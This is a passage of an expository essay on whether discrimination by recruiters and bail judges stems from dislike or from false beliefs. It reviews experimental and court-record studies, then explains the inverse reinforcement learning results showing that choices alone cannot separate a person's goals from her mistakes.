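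Bohren and colleagues also use the correction to test motive, since a survey would record a belief that grew out of dislike as an ordinary mistake. They argue that credible information should sway employers who were simply misinformed, but not those who use their beliefs to excuse dislike. They conclude from this test that false beliefs caused most of the initial discrimination.

That seems a reasonable reading of the nationality result, with some reservations. Employers might have changed their offers because they guessed that the researchers wanted them to, although Bohren and colleagues cite evidence that this effect is usually small. The researchers also didn't ask for employers' beliefs a second time, so nobody can tell whether those who kept favoring Indians doubted the figures or accepted them and favored Indians anyway. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth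 and Wohlfart, 2021) gives advice on both measuring how beliefs change and guarding against participants' wish to please.

The test is much weaker when employers do not respond. Suppose someone shows the recruiter that group B averages 60, and she still demands a score of 70. She may dislike the group, but she may also distrust the figure or think her own applicants are worse than the group's average. Ruzzier and Woo (2023) model employers with confirmation bias, a tendency to discount evidence against what they already think, and find that these employers never fully correct their false beliefs. This bias is a fault in reasoning and can occur without dislike.

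Still, dislike probably protects some false beliefs. *Bias-Motivated Updating in an Online Labor Market* (2022) reports an experiment in which employers' responses to information about the productivity of Black and white workers depended on their implicit biases, which are automatic associations that people may not be aware of. The registration for a study on the same question, *Inaccurate Beliefs & Bias-Motivated Updating*, notes as an everyday parallel that Americans hold false beliefs about household income by race even though the Census Bureau publishes the correct figures. There is a case for correcting decisions that rest on a false belief even when someone holds on to it because she dislikes a group, but we can no longer be very confident that she would welcome the correction.

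Information about groups can also do harm. Bohren and colleagues warn that telling recruiters about a real difference, even one smaller than they had imagined, may lead them to give it more weight. In a related survey experiment, summarised in the Institute for Gender and the Economy's *How we talk about discrimination affects discriminatory behaviours*, people who read about the theory of statistical discrimination came to believe more strongly in stereotypes and to find using them more acceptable.

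### Better evidence about the applicant

Researchers can instead give employers more evidence about each person, without trying to change what employers believe about groups. Bohren and colleagues show that this can also separate dislike from belief, provided the extra evidence is of the same kind, such as five customer reviews instead of one.

With one test, the recruiter requires 70 from B applicants whether she dislikes them (a threshold of 65, a believed average of 60) or underrates them (a threshold of 60, a believed average of 50). If everyone instead takes two equally reliable tests and submits the average, reliability rises from one half to two thirds, and she relies less on her beliefs about the group. The score she requires falls to 67.5 if she dislikes B applicants and to 65 if she underrates them. With a very large number of tests, the two figures approach 65 and 60. She requires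 60 from group A, so adding tests eventually removes a gap caused by her beliefs about group B, but not one caused by dislike. This method does not show whether her beliefs were true.

In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, the racial gap grew with the quality of the résumé, but this does not show that dislike motivated employers. The stronger résumés added a mixture of honors, skills and experience, and employers may have thought that each of these was more informative for one group than for the other.

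In *Identifying and Overcoming Gender Barriers in Tech*, Feld, Ip and colleagues (2022) studied a setting closer to real recruitment. They measured the skills of people who had applied for a programming job, then paid human resources and technology professionals to predict each applicant's performance from their résumé. The professionals expected women to perform worse than men, and the evidence was consistent with inaccurate statistical discrimination. This belief was strongest among the female professionals, which is hard to explain as hostility to women. They were also more likely to forget that the people who apply for a job may differ from their group as a whole, a mistake called selection neglect. When the professionals received extra information about applicants' aptitude or personality, they no longer rated men and women differently.

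Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) report a similar result from field experiments in technology recruitment. Evaluators rated women lower than men, but the gap closed when they also saw scores that an AI tool had given the applicants. This finding is useful to employers who want a remedy, but it is weaker evidence about the original cause, because a clear score leaves less room for any belief about a group, true or false, to affect the rating.

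Both studies suggest that the lesson of the online maths quiz extends beyond amateurs, but they do not show how much of the gap between Emily and Lakisha comes from mistaken beliefs. In the quiz, employers read a few lines of text about someone they would never meet, and Bohren and colleagues acknowledge that this may have weakened any dislike. A recruiter choosing a colleague has more reason to act on her feelings about people. She also sees much richer evidence and may have years of experience with earlier hires. That experience could have corrected her beliefs, or left them unchanged if she rarely hired from group B.

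More recent field evidence concerns what employers do rather than what they believe. *Behaviorally designed training leads to more diverse hiring* (Arslan, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which training changed whom an organisation hired. The training could have worked by correcting recruiters' beliefs, changing what they care about, or reminding them of a goal they already had, so the result does not show what had been limiting diversity.

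A company that wants to correct its recruiters' beliefs also needs true averages to show them, which are harder to get for work than for a maths quiz. Bohren and colleagues cite research on baseball in which minority pitchers expected umpires to be biased against them and changed how they pitched, which lowered their measured performance. Other studies have found that bias can distort the measured productivity of grocery store workers. If a company showed its recruiters averages distorted in this way, the averages would seem to confirm a false belief.

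## Bail in New York: testing judges for bias and for mistakes

Unlike most employers, New York City's bail courts come close to assigning cases to decision-makers at random and agreeing on one measure of a good decision. Shortly after an arrest, a judge decides in a hearing of a few minutes whether the defendant can go free until trial. She sees the charge, the criminal record and a recommendation based on a six-item checklist. She can release the defendant on a promise to return, or set cash bail and keep the defendant in jail if he can't pay it. She is not supposed to consider guilt or punishment. In most states, judges weigh the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime before trial. Under New York law, they are supposed to consider only the risk of a missed court date. Judges may not treat a racial group more harshly, even if membership of the group carries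 real information about risk.

A rotating schedule assigns judges to shifts, so people arrested at the same time and place get a strict or a lenient judge more or less by chance. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used this to study 595,186 cases that 268 judges heard between 2008 and 2013. The judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. The gap is 7.2 percentage points, or 6.8 among cases from the same court and time. Among those released, Black defendants were 6.6 points more likely to miss court or be rearrested, so some of the gap might reflect a real difference in risk.

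The court records have a selective labels problem, because nobody knows what the 27% of defendants who stayed in jail would have done if judges had released them.

### Borderline defendants

Gary Becker, who proposed the basic model of taste-based discrimination, also proposed the outcome test. In bail decisions, the test compares marginal defendants, those a judge is only just willing to release. If she applies the same standard to everybody, her marginal white and marginal Black defendants should be equally risky. If the marginal white defendants turn out to be riskier, she has been accepting more risk when releasing white defendants than when releasing Black ones.

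Comparing the average misconduct rates of released defendants can be misleading about which group a judge favors. Suppose a judge releases white defendants whose risk of misconduct is 40% or less, but Black defendants only if their risk is 30% or less. Of the white defendants she releases, four-fifths have a risk of 10% and the rest have a risk of 40%, so 16% commit misconduct. Of the Black defendants she releases, half have a risk of 10% and half have a risk of 30%, so 20% commit misconduct. Someone who compared only these rates would conclude that she favors Black defendants, although she holds them to a stricter limit. Economists call this the infra-marginality problem.

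Court files don't record which defendants were borderline. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018), in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, estimated the risk of releasing these defendants by comparing judges in Miami and Philadelphia, where assignment was also close to random. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 white defendants and police rearrest nine of them, while a more lenient judge releases 70 and police rearrest 13. The ten extra releases lead to four extra arrests, so the rearrest rate among borderline defendants is 40%. This assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would.

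Arnold, Dobbie and Yang estimated that marginal white defendants were 22 or 23 percentage points more likely to be rearrested than marginal Black defendants, depending on how they weighted the judges. These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 10 to 12 points. A simple comparison of averages, with the usual statistical controls, put white defendants 0.7 points lower, which looks like a slight bias against them. The updated *Online Appendix* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2020) reports that the gap between marginal defendants was 26 points in Miami but less than 5 in Philadelphia, where the standard error was 18. The evidence of bias therefore comes mainly from Miami, where trial judges covered bail hearings on one or two weekends a year.

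### Dislike and stereotypes produce the same result

A judge who fails the outcome test may dislike Black defendants or may overestimate their risk. As with the recruiter's cut-offs, we can't tell which from outcome data alone. A judge with a limit of 40% who overestimates every Black defendant's risk by 10 points makes the same decisions as a well-informed judge who uses a limit of 30% for Black defendants.

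Arnold, Dobbie and Yang think stereotypes are the likelier explanation, though they call their evidence suggestive. Both Black and white judges showed the bias, which most theories of racial hostility do not predict. The bias was also larger among inexperienced judges, who have had less chance to correct a false impression. Rearrests were only 6% more common among Black defendants than among white defendants, but rearrests for violent crimes were 50% more common. People tend to exaggerate this kind of difference, and a judge who associates Black defendants with the violent cases will overestimate the risk that a typical Black defendant poses.

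In New York, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull found less racial bias among newly appointed judges, whereas the argument from experience predicts more. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they use different courts and different measures of experience, but experience looks like a poor guide to whether a judge's bias is a mistake.

Researchers also disagree about what the outcome test should count as bias. A judge might be stricter with anyone facing a drug charge, whatever their race, even though the charge does not predict misconduct. If Black defendants face such charges more often, her marginal Black defendants will be less risky on average. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang count this as racial bias. *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2020) uses a narrower definition, under which a judge is biased only if she applies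 different standards to defendants who are alike in everything but race. In response to that paper, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang corrected their formal definition to refer to defendants at the margin instead of observably identical defendants. Their estimate hardly changed when they reweighted the cases so that Black and white defendants had similar charges and records, so the choice of definition matters less in their data than it could in principle.

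### Defendants who would have behaved alike

A judge who relies on accurate statistical discrimination passes the outcome test, but she may still keep a Black defendant in jail because other Black defendants would have missed hearings, even if this defendant would have attended every one.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull designed their New York study to detect this too. They ask whether judges release Black and white defendants at the same rate when the defendants would behave the same way if released. They call any difference disparate impact, after the legal doctrine. To calculate it, they need the share of all defendants of each race, including those judges detained, who would commit misconduct if released.

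Cases are assigned to judges at random, so if one judge released everybody, the misconduct rates among her defendants would give these shares. No judge does, so Arnold, Dobbie and Hull plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, separately by race, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. Their main estimates of average risk are 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants.

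One can use these averages to work out how judges treated people who would have behaved alike. The table shows this calculation for the unadjusted citywide rates.

| Per 1,000 defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no misconduct | 563 | 464 |
| Released, misconduct | 204 | 231 |
| Would not commit misconduct if released (estimate) | 654 | 564 |
| Would commit misconduct if released (estimate) | 346 | 436 |
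| Release rate among those who would not | 86% | 82% |
| Release rate among those who would | 59% | 53% |

Each release rate is the number of defendants released divided by the estimated number of defendants in that group, for example 563 out of 654. Black defendants are released less often in both rows, by about 4 and 6 points. About 39% of all defendants would commit misconduct, so weighting the two differences by each row's share of defendants gives an average of 4.7 points, out of the raw gap of 7.2.

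Arnold, Dobbie and Hull make the calculation judge by judge and adjust for court and time. They find that 4.2 points of the 6.8-point gap in release rates, or 62%, remain when they compare defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The other 2.6 points reflect the difference in average risk. About 87% of judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants who would have behaved the same way. To close the gap, the city's judges would have had to release about 2,600 more Black defendants a year, or detain about 2,600 more white defendants.

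The result depends only slightly on how they extend the trend. A straight line puts average risk at 33.8% for white defendants and 40.0% for Black defendants, which raises the unexplained part of the gap to 5.4 points, or 79% of the total. When they don't extrapolate and rely only on what can be established from judges with release rates of 90%, they put the unexplained part between 4 and 7 points. If white risk is 34.6%, Black risk would have to be 51.6% for the unexplained part to disappear, and none of their estimates is close to that. The adjustment for court and time is a weaker point. When they let these effects differ between judges, the estimates stayed similar but became too imprecise to rule out an unexplained gap of zero.

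Many studies of racial gaps instead compare defendants with the same charges and criminal records. Adding those controls here would shrink the gap from 4.2 points to 3.5. The smaller figure is not necessarily fairer, because controlling for prior arrests can hide some of the harm to Black defendants. This happens if they have more prior arrests and judges give those arrests more weight than they deserve as predictors.

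### Dividing the gap into causes

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull fit a model to find out why judges treat similar defendants differently. The model is much like the recruiter's decision rule, with a noisy signal of future misconduct in place of the test score. In the model, both the limits and the quality of the signals can differ by race and by judge.

Court records alone can't determine all these quantities. For each race, the records give a release rate and a misconduct rate for each of 268 judges, which makes 536 facts, but the model has 537 unknowns. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull therefore assume that the noise in the signals follows a bell curve and that judges' limits and skills are spread around an average in a particular way. They also assume that judges estimate risk accurately, although a model in which judges have false beliefs about risk would fit the data equally well.

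With these assumptions, they estimate a misconduct rate of 65.1% for marginal white defendants and 57.6% for marginal Black defendants. The difference, 7.4 points before rounding, is their evidence of racial bias, though with a standard error of 3.8 it is barely statistically significant. They also find two sources of statistical discrimination. Black defendants' higher average risk leads judges to release fewer of them, while less informative signals about them lead judges to release more. Less informative signals have this effect because average risk is below most judges' limits, so a judge who has learned little about a defendant tends to release him.

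Some of these influences widen the gap and others narrow it, so they can't be read as shares of a whole. The next table shows how changing the judges in the model affects the gap between Black and white defendants who would behave alike. The researchers can equalize treatment by changing how judges handle either Black or white defendants, and the results depend on which group they choose. A negative number means that white defendants do worse.

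| Change to the judges | Changing treatment of Black defendants | Changing treatment of white defendants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 points | 4.7 points |
| No racial bias | −4.2 points | −0.6 points |
| No racial bias, equally informative signals | 3.9 points | 6.2 points |

Removing racial bias alone would more than eliminate the gap. But if the signals were also equally informative, a gap of about the original size would return, entirely because of the difference in average risk. Attributing a fixed percentage of the gap to bias would be misleading.

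The model does not separate values from errors either. "Racial bias" in the table covers both disliking Black defendants and overestimating their risk. Statistical discrimination in the model is accurate by assumption, so it is not a factual error, though a judge may not lawfully rely on it.

Correcting the judges would also require a choice between standards of fairness. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull simulate quotas that set each judge's release rate by race, leaving aside whether such quotas would be legal. The quotas could nearly eliminate the racial gap in release rates among defendants who would behave alike. But marginal white defendants would still be 1.3 to 3.9 points riskier than marginal Black defendants, so the judges would fail the outcome test. When groups differ in average risk or in how informative their signals are, no set of release rates can satisfy both standards.

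### Looking for mistakes directly

Another test is whether any set of values could explain a judge's decisions. If none could, the judge must be making mistakes. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) applies this test to the New York records, and the detailed figures below come from that version of the paper. Rambachan assumes that a judge wants to avoid both jailing people who would have come to court and releasing people who then miss it, but may give these errors any relative weight. He also allows for the judge learning things in the courtroom that nobody records.

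He proves that, without further assumptions, the decisions could always be rational. If every characteristic of a defendant may affect what the judge values, she might want to be lenient with 30-year-olds charged with theft and strict with 31-year-olds charged with fraud. The only requirement is that, within each such category, the people she detained could have been at least as risky as those she released. And if the missing outcomes could take any value, perhaps everyone she detained would have failed to appear, and she correctly inferred this from something in the courtroom. Inferring values from behavior raises this difficulty in general.

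Rambachan makes mistakes detectable by adding two things. The first is an exclusion restriction, an assumption that a given characteristic affects a decision-maker's beliefs but not their values. For example, a history of missed court dates may change how likely a judge thinks another missed date is, but not how much she would mind it. The second is a limit on the missing outcomes, which he gets by comparing judges who see similar defendants.

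Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants with clean records, and 12 of those miss court. Even if all ten detained defendants would also have missed it, at most 22 of every 100 would miss court if released. A stricter judge releases 60 of every 100 such defendants, and six miss court. Of the 40 she detains, at most 16 would have missed it, or 40%. Suppose she also releases some defendants of the same race with bad records, and half of them miss court. She is releasing people with a 50% risk while jailing people whose average risk is at most 40%. However she weighs missed court dates against unnecessary detention, she could do better by detaining more people with bad records and releasing more with clean ones. Only a preference for people with bad records could justify her choices, and the exclusion restriction rules that out.

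Rambachan looked for such misrankings in the decisions of the 25 busiest judges, each of whom heard at least 5,000 cases. Since few defendants have exactly the same characteristics, he trained a model on other judges' cases to predict missed court dates and sorted defendants into ten levels of predicted risk. The table shows the share of the 25 judges whose decisions no permitted set of values could explain. The last column adjusts for false alarms from testing many judges.

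| What may affect a judge's values | Uncorrected | Corrected for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| None of the recorded characteristics | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and felony charge | 56% | 32% |

The published version, Rambachan (2024), estimates that at least 20% of judges, or five of the 25 tested, make systematic prediction mistakes. The true share could be higher because some mistakes may be too small for the test to detect. The estimate also depends on the exclusion restriction. A judge might be lenient with defendants who have jobs or children because she cares about what jail would do to them, and her decisions could then look like poor predictions.

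The mistakes Rambachan detected are mostly cases where judges underreact to differences in risk. Suppose the true risk is 20% for one defendant and 80% for another, but a judge acts as if the risks were 33% and 67%. She has them in the right order but treats them as more alike than they are. Rambachan finds this pattern wherever his estimates are precise enough to tell. The largest misrankings all involve defendants whose predicted risk is very low or very high, and most also involve Black defendants.

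### When prejudice counts as a preference

If the test allows race to affect a judge's values, it compares only defendants of the same race. A judge who released white defendants with risks of up to 50% but Black defendants only with risks of up to 10% would pass, provided she ranked defendants correctly by risk within each race. Her harsher treatment of Black defendants would count as a preference. So would a false belief that all Black defendants are riskier than they are, since it has the same effect as a lower limit. Allowing for such preferences makes a finding of error more convincing, because the finding holds even if the judge is prejudiced, but passing the test is then no evidence of equal treatment.

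A researcher could instead exclude race from the judge's values because the law forbids her to act on it. Rambachan mentions such social and legal norms as one way to justify an exclusion restriction. The same judge could then fail the test, and the researcher would record a prediction mistake even if the judge knew every defendant's risk exactly and disliked Black defendants. The two analyses use the same decisions but make different normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what someone values or what counts as a mistake that the researcher cannot infer from the judge's behavior.

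In Rambachan's results, allowing for racial preferences did not change the corrected figure of 24%. The mistakes he detected therefore seem to be largely failures to distinguish between defendants of the same race, and correcting them would not necessarily narrow the racial gap.

### Replacing judges with an algorithm

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) had earlier compared judges with an algorithm that predicts defendants' behavior. According to Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, the results showed that the algorithm could reduce crime, the jail population and racial disparities at the same time, without using race. The 2017 working-paper version also modeled the judges' own decisions, and the results suggested that judges treat noise as signal. This may be related to the underreaction that Rambachan found, since a judge who gives weight to a defendant's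 manner has less attention left for the record.

Rambachan points out that this comparison pools the judges. It shows that they make mistakes only if they all share the same values, apply them equally to every defendant, and have equally good private information. His test drops those assumptions by examining each judge separately.

He then estimates what would happen if an algorithm made the decisions instead. The answer depends on how bad it is to jail someone who would have come to court, compared with releasing someone who doesn't. Because it is uncertain whether detained defendants would have come to court, he compares the worst results that the data allow.

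For the judges whose mistakes he detected, replacing every decision with the algorithm's improves the result under most weightings. But if an unnecessary detention is between 0.3 and 0.8 times as bad as a missed court date, full replacement brings no improvement or makes things worse. Under some weightings, it lowers his measure of social welfare by up to 25%. This is probably because these judges have useful information about medium-risk defendants that the algorithm lacks. When the algorithm decides only the cases with very low or very high predicted risk, where the mistakes occur, the result is never worse than the judges' own and is up to 20% better. Automating the decisions of judges who passed the test can also do harm.

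This supports correcting particular decisions rather than replacing judges. But Rambachan's measure of welfare gives no weight to fairness between groups, so a rule that scores well on it could still leave a large racial gap. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) have since used the New York data to build algorithms designed to avoid such disparities.

### Whether recorded misconduct reflects policing

All these studies rely on records of what defendants did after release, but rearrests also depend on policing. Suppose Black and white defendants commit new crimes equally often, but police catch Black offenders more often. The data will then show a higher risk among Black defendants, and researchers will attribute too much of the gap in release rates to risk.

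Arnold, Dobbie and Hull accept this possibility but argue that it makes their estimate conservative. If judges care about crimes rather than arrests, and police are more likely to arrest Black defendants who reoffend, then the true gap between defendants who would behave alike is probably larger than 4.2 points. They also repeated the analysis using only missed court dates, which depend less on police decisions, and found a similar gap. This second reply is more persuasive because missed court dates are also the only risk that New York law tells judges to consider. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang likewise argue that biased policing would lead them to understate the bias of judges in Miami and Philadelphia. But their data included missed court dates only for Philadelphia, and the estimates there were too imprecise to be conclusive.

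Discrimination in housing or employment may make some defendants more likely to offend or miss court, and even a perfect record of misconduct would not show this. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull hold such differences in risk fixed to isolate what happens at the bail hearing. By their measure, a judge could treat Black and white defendants equally and still detain more Black defendants, some of them because of risks that discrimination elsewhere had helped create.

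## Why choices alone cannot separate values from errors

To show that some bail judges make mistakes, Rambachan had to assume that certain facts about a defendant do not affect what a judge values. Computer scientists have found that they need the same kind of assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what people want from what they do.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives each action a number, and a system learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward. The rewards for chess are easy to specify, such as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Rewards for scrambling an egg or choosing a good colleague are much harder to specify, so researchers watch people do the task and search for a reward function that would explain their behavior.

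Economists developed nearly the same mathematics to infer consumers' preferences, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. A system that copies past choices is reliable only in situations like those in the record, but one with the right goal can also act sensibly in new ones. The employer has another reason to be interested, because a method that could separate the recruiter's goals from her mistakes would let a system pursue the goals without repeating the mistakes.

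Most methods for inferring preferences from choices assume that people choose the best action for their goals, apart from random slips. Systematic mistakes break this assumption. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A method that allows only for random slips will infer that this person wants to smoke.

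### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without assuming anything about how rational a person is. They describe the person by a reward R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which is how she turns what she wants into actions. The planner includes her false beliefs, biases and limited foresight. Together they produce her policy π, which is what she would do in every possible situation:

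p(R) = π

A planner and a reward are compatible with a policy if together they produce exactly the behavior it describes. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the whole policy, so more observation cannot help. The only remaining task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward.

Suppose a recruiter accepts applicants from group A who score at least 60 on a test and applicants from group B who score at least 70. The test has a reliability of 0.5, and both groups have a true average of 60. If rejecting an applicant has a value of 0 to her, at least three explanations fit her decisions.

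On the dislike account, her planner is rational and her beliefs are accurate, but her reward includes a penalty of 5 points for hiring from group B. On the stereotype account, her reward does not depend on group, but her planner uses a false average of 50 for group B. On the reversal account, her beliefs are accurate and her reward is the opposite of the one in the dislike account, so she wants weak salespeople and prefers group B, but her planner always picks the option she wants less.

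The table shows what hiring is worth to her, on each account, when an applicant scores 66.

| Account | Reward for hiring from A | Reward for hiring from B | Believed average of B | A applicant scoring 66 | B applicant scoring 66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | performance − 60 | performance − 65 | 60 | +3 | −2 |
| Stereotype | performance − 60 | performance − 60 | 50 | +3 | −2 |
| Reversal | 60 − performance | 65 − performance | 60 | −3 | +2 |

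On the dislike and stereotype accounts, she hires when the value is above 0, so she hires the A applicant and rejects the B applicant. On the reversal account, she hires when the value is below 0 and makes the same two decisions. Her decisions about other applicants would not distinguish the accounts either. For a B applicant with score s, the value is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5s − 65 on the dislike account and 0.5 × 50 + 0.5s − 60 on the stereotype account, and both equal 0.5s − 35.

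A system that pursues the recruiter's reward using accurate beliefs will act differently under each account. If she dislikes group B, the system will keep the cut-off of 70. If she holds a stereotype, it will lower the cut-off to 60. On the reversal account, it will hire exactly the people she now turns away.

### The no-free-lunch result

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. Their one-line proof uses a planner that outputs the policy whatever the reward is. For example, the recruiter might want to hire only left-handed people but have a planner that applies the cut-offs of 60 and 70 regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a no-free-lunch result, after theorems showing that no optimization method is better than the others without assumptions about the problem. They also see it as a case of David Hume's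 argument that facts about what is do not imply what ought to be.

Other ambiguities in inferring rewards are less serious. Doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best, so nobody needs to know the scale. Observers can often resolve others by watching a rational person in different settings, and Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two sufficiently different settings can be enough. But the split between planner and reward stays ambiguous even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation.

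The ambiguity also leaves a system with no safe course of action. Regret is the difference between the most reward a system could have obtained and the reward it did obtain. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the system does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible. The record of choices cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with the record.

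### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. The theory that a recruiter secretly wants left-handed staff seems needlessly complicated, so the principle might be expected to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether it does, measuring complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that can output a description of something.

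They first show that no compatible account can be much simpler than the policy, because a program that outputs a planner and a reward needs only one more short instruction, applying the planner to the reward, to output the policy. They then construct three accounts that are close to this minimum, since each takes only a few extra instructions to build from the policy. In one, the recruiter wants nothing, and her planner follows the policy out of habit. In another, she gets a reward of 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, so she wants to do exactly what she does. The third reverses both the planner and the reward of the second, so she always acts against what she wants.

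None of them separates goals from mistakes in a way an employer could use. Yet an employer who copies the recruiter's decisions in effect accepts the account in which her decisions are exactly what she wants. Rawat and Rust describe a similar trick in economics, in which a researcher fits any behavior perfectly by setting each action's reward to the logarithm of how often people choose it.

Preferring simpler explanations cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite either. Reversing any explanation takes only two minus signs, one on the planner and one on the reward, which hardly lengthen the program.

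For the remaining step, Armstrong and Mindermann argue but do not prove that any account people would find reasonable is much more complex than these degenerate ones, because it must specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They concede that complexity depends on the programming language, and that someone could design a language in which the true account has the shortest program. But designing that language would require already knowing the true account.

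Even without the strange accounts, Occam's razor can't settle whether the recruiter is acting on dislike or a stereotype, because neither account is noticeably simpler. Each adds one number to a description of an unbiased recruiter, either the penalty of 5 for dislike or the false average of 50 for the stereotype.

### Normative assumptions

People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Hardly anyone would take the reversal account of the recruiter seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn from observing behavior. They call these normative assumptions.

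One such assumption is that people generally try to get what they want. Researchers may build it into a model without much discussion because it seems so natural. Rambachan's model assumes that a judge considers it bad, or at best neutral, to jail someone who would have come to court or to release someone who will not. This rules out a judge who wants to jail people who would have come to court but misjudges who they are.

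Economists can also separate values from errors with an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some factor does not affect preferences. Rambachan proved that without one, a judge's decisions could always be rational. If the employer assumes that group membership cannot affect what the recruiter wants, then dislike cannot explain her higher cut-off for group B. The cut-off must come from her beliefs, and since the groups have the same average, her belief about group B is an error.

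Economists often assume rational expectations instead, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong identifying assumption, and they describe a study of professional tennis players that avoided it by taking the goal as known. The players presumably want to win, so the researchers could infer their beliefs about their chances from where they chose to serve. Given the same record of the recruiter's choices, someone who treated sales as the known goal would infer a false belief, while someone who assumed rational expectations would infer dislike.

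Rambachan suggests several ways to choose an exclusion restriction. A researcher can follow established practice, adopt a social or legal view of what ought not to matter, or report how the conclusions change under different restrictions. The last approach is the most candid. It worked fairly well for the bail judges, because the share found to make mistakes did not depend much on whether race was assumed to affect their values. For the recruiter, it would only show that the answer depends entirely on the assumption.

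### Modeling known biases

A program can explicitly account for many of the common mistakes psychologists have described. Evans and colleagues wrote one that considers people with different goals, false beliefs and degrees of hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's pull rises steeply as it gets close. In their example, Alice walks toward a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. If she had wanted a donut all along, she would have gone to a nearer branch. The program infers that either her choices are very random or she prefers the cafe but gives in to temptation at close range. In another test, someone chose donuts two times out of three, and the program still gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe.

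Evans and colleagues also showed walks like Alice's to 120 people who had already seen evidence that she preferred the cafe. These people, too, rated temptation as the best explanation. But when the researchers allowed for false beliefs, several explanations often remained. Someone who takes a longer route might be avoiding the donut shop, or heading for a noodle shop without knowing it is closed.

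The method assumes that the programmer's list includes the true bias in roughly the right mathematical form. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found in simulations that treating a biased person as rational apart from random slips can be worse than ignoring the behavior. But with the right model, a bias can help reveal what a person values. A rational driver might merge the same way whether or not she likes speed, whereas a short-sighted driver who likes speed pulls out to overtake, which reveals her preference.

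A programmer could easily add the recruiter's possible biases to the list, but dislike, a false belief and many mixtures of the two fit her record equally well, so the program's relative confidence in them will stay whatever the programmer set at the start. Alice's temptation is easier to detect because her choices change as she gets closer to the shop. The recruiter's choices would reveal her motives in a similar way only if something in her situation changed, such as the reliability of the test.

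*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies joint inference to language models that were meant to have particular preferences. Estimating both the models' preferences and the flaws in their decision-making predicted new choices better than assuming the intended preferences and estimating only the flaws. Testing predictions is useful when accounts predict different choices. It cannot help with the recruiter, because all three accounts predict the same decision for every applicant who takes the present test.

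### Learning biases where the goal is known

One could learn how a person plans from tasks where her goal is known, rather than listing her biases in advance, and then use this to infer her goals elsewhere. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tried this with simulated people who moved around a grid to collect rewards. Some were short-sighted, some overconfident, and some gave in to temptation. The researchers trained a neural network on 7,000 examples with known rewards to learn how these people planned, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others.

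The measure of success was the share of the available reward that a system would collect if it planned perfectly for the inferred goals. On average it collected 89% with the learned planner, 80% when the same kind of network assumed rational behavior with random slips, and 67% when it assumed perfect rationality. But the neural network was an imprecise planner. When the simulated people were rational, the learned planner achieved 87%, whereas an exact rational planner achieved 98%.

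Shah and colleagues also tried to learn planners and rewards together, without any known rewards. This worked well if they first trained the network to imitate a rational person, which amounts to assuming that people are close to rational. Without that initial training, the system collected almost none of the available reward, and in one version its reward was slightly negative. One would expect this result if the method cannot tell a goal from its opposite.

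The employer could test the recruiter with a contest that uses files from a period when the company hired everyone who applied. She picks people she will never meet, earns a bonus for every point their performance is above 60, and loses money for every point below. Her beliefs explain the gap if she still demands 70 from group B, and dislike explains it if she drops to 60. This contest, which resembles the experiment in which employers bid for workers on a maths quiz, comes closer to settling which explanation is right than a list of biases does.

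The contest works only if the recruiter cares about nothing but money in it and forms expectations the same way she does at work. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that people plan alike across tasks, since people may have different rules of thumb for different tasks. A recruiter who thinks carefully about her bonus might rely on a stereotype in her ordinary work, and the employer would then mistake the stereotype for dislike.

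*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) makes the opposite assumption, that people's goal stayed the same across the demonstrations it combines, even though they paid attention to different things. An employer could similarly ask the recruiter to look again at the references of B applicants. If she then accepted more B applicants, he could attribute the change to attention, as long as his request had not also changed what she wanted.

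### Using people's agreement about what is irrational

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that researchers can find a small set of shared normative assumptions and build them into their methods. These assumptions would probably be enough to reject the reversal account. Most people would also call a false belief about group B a mistake.

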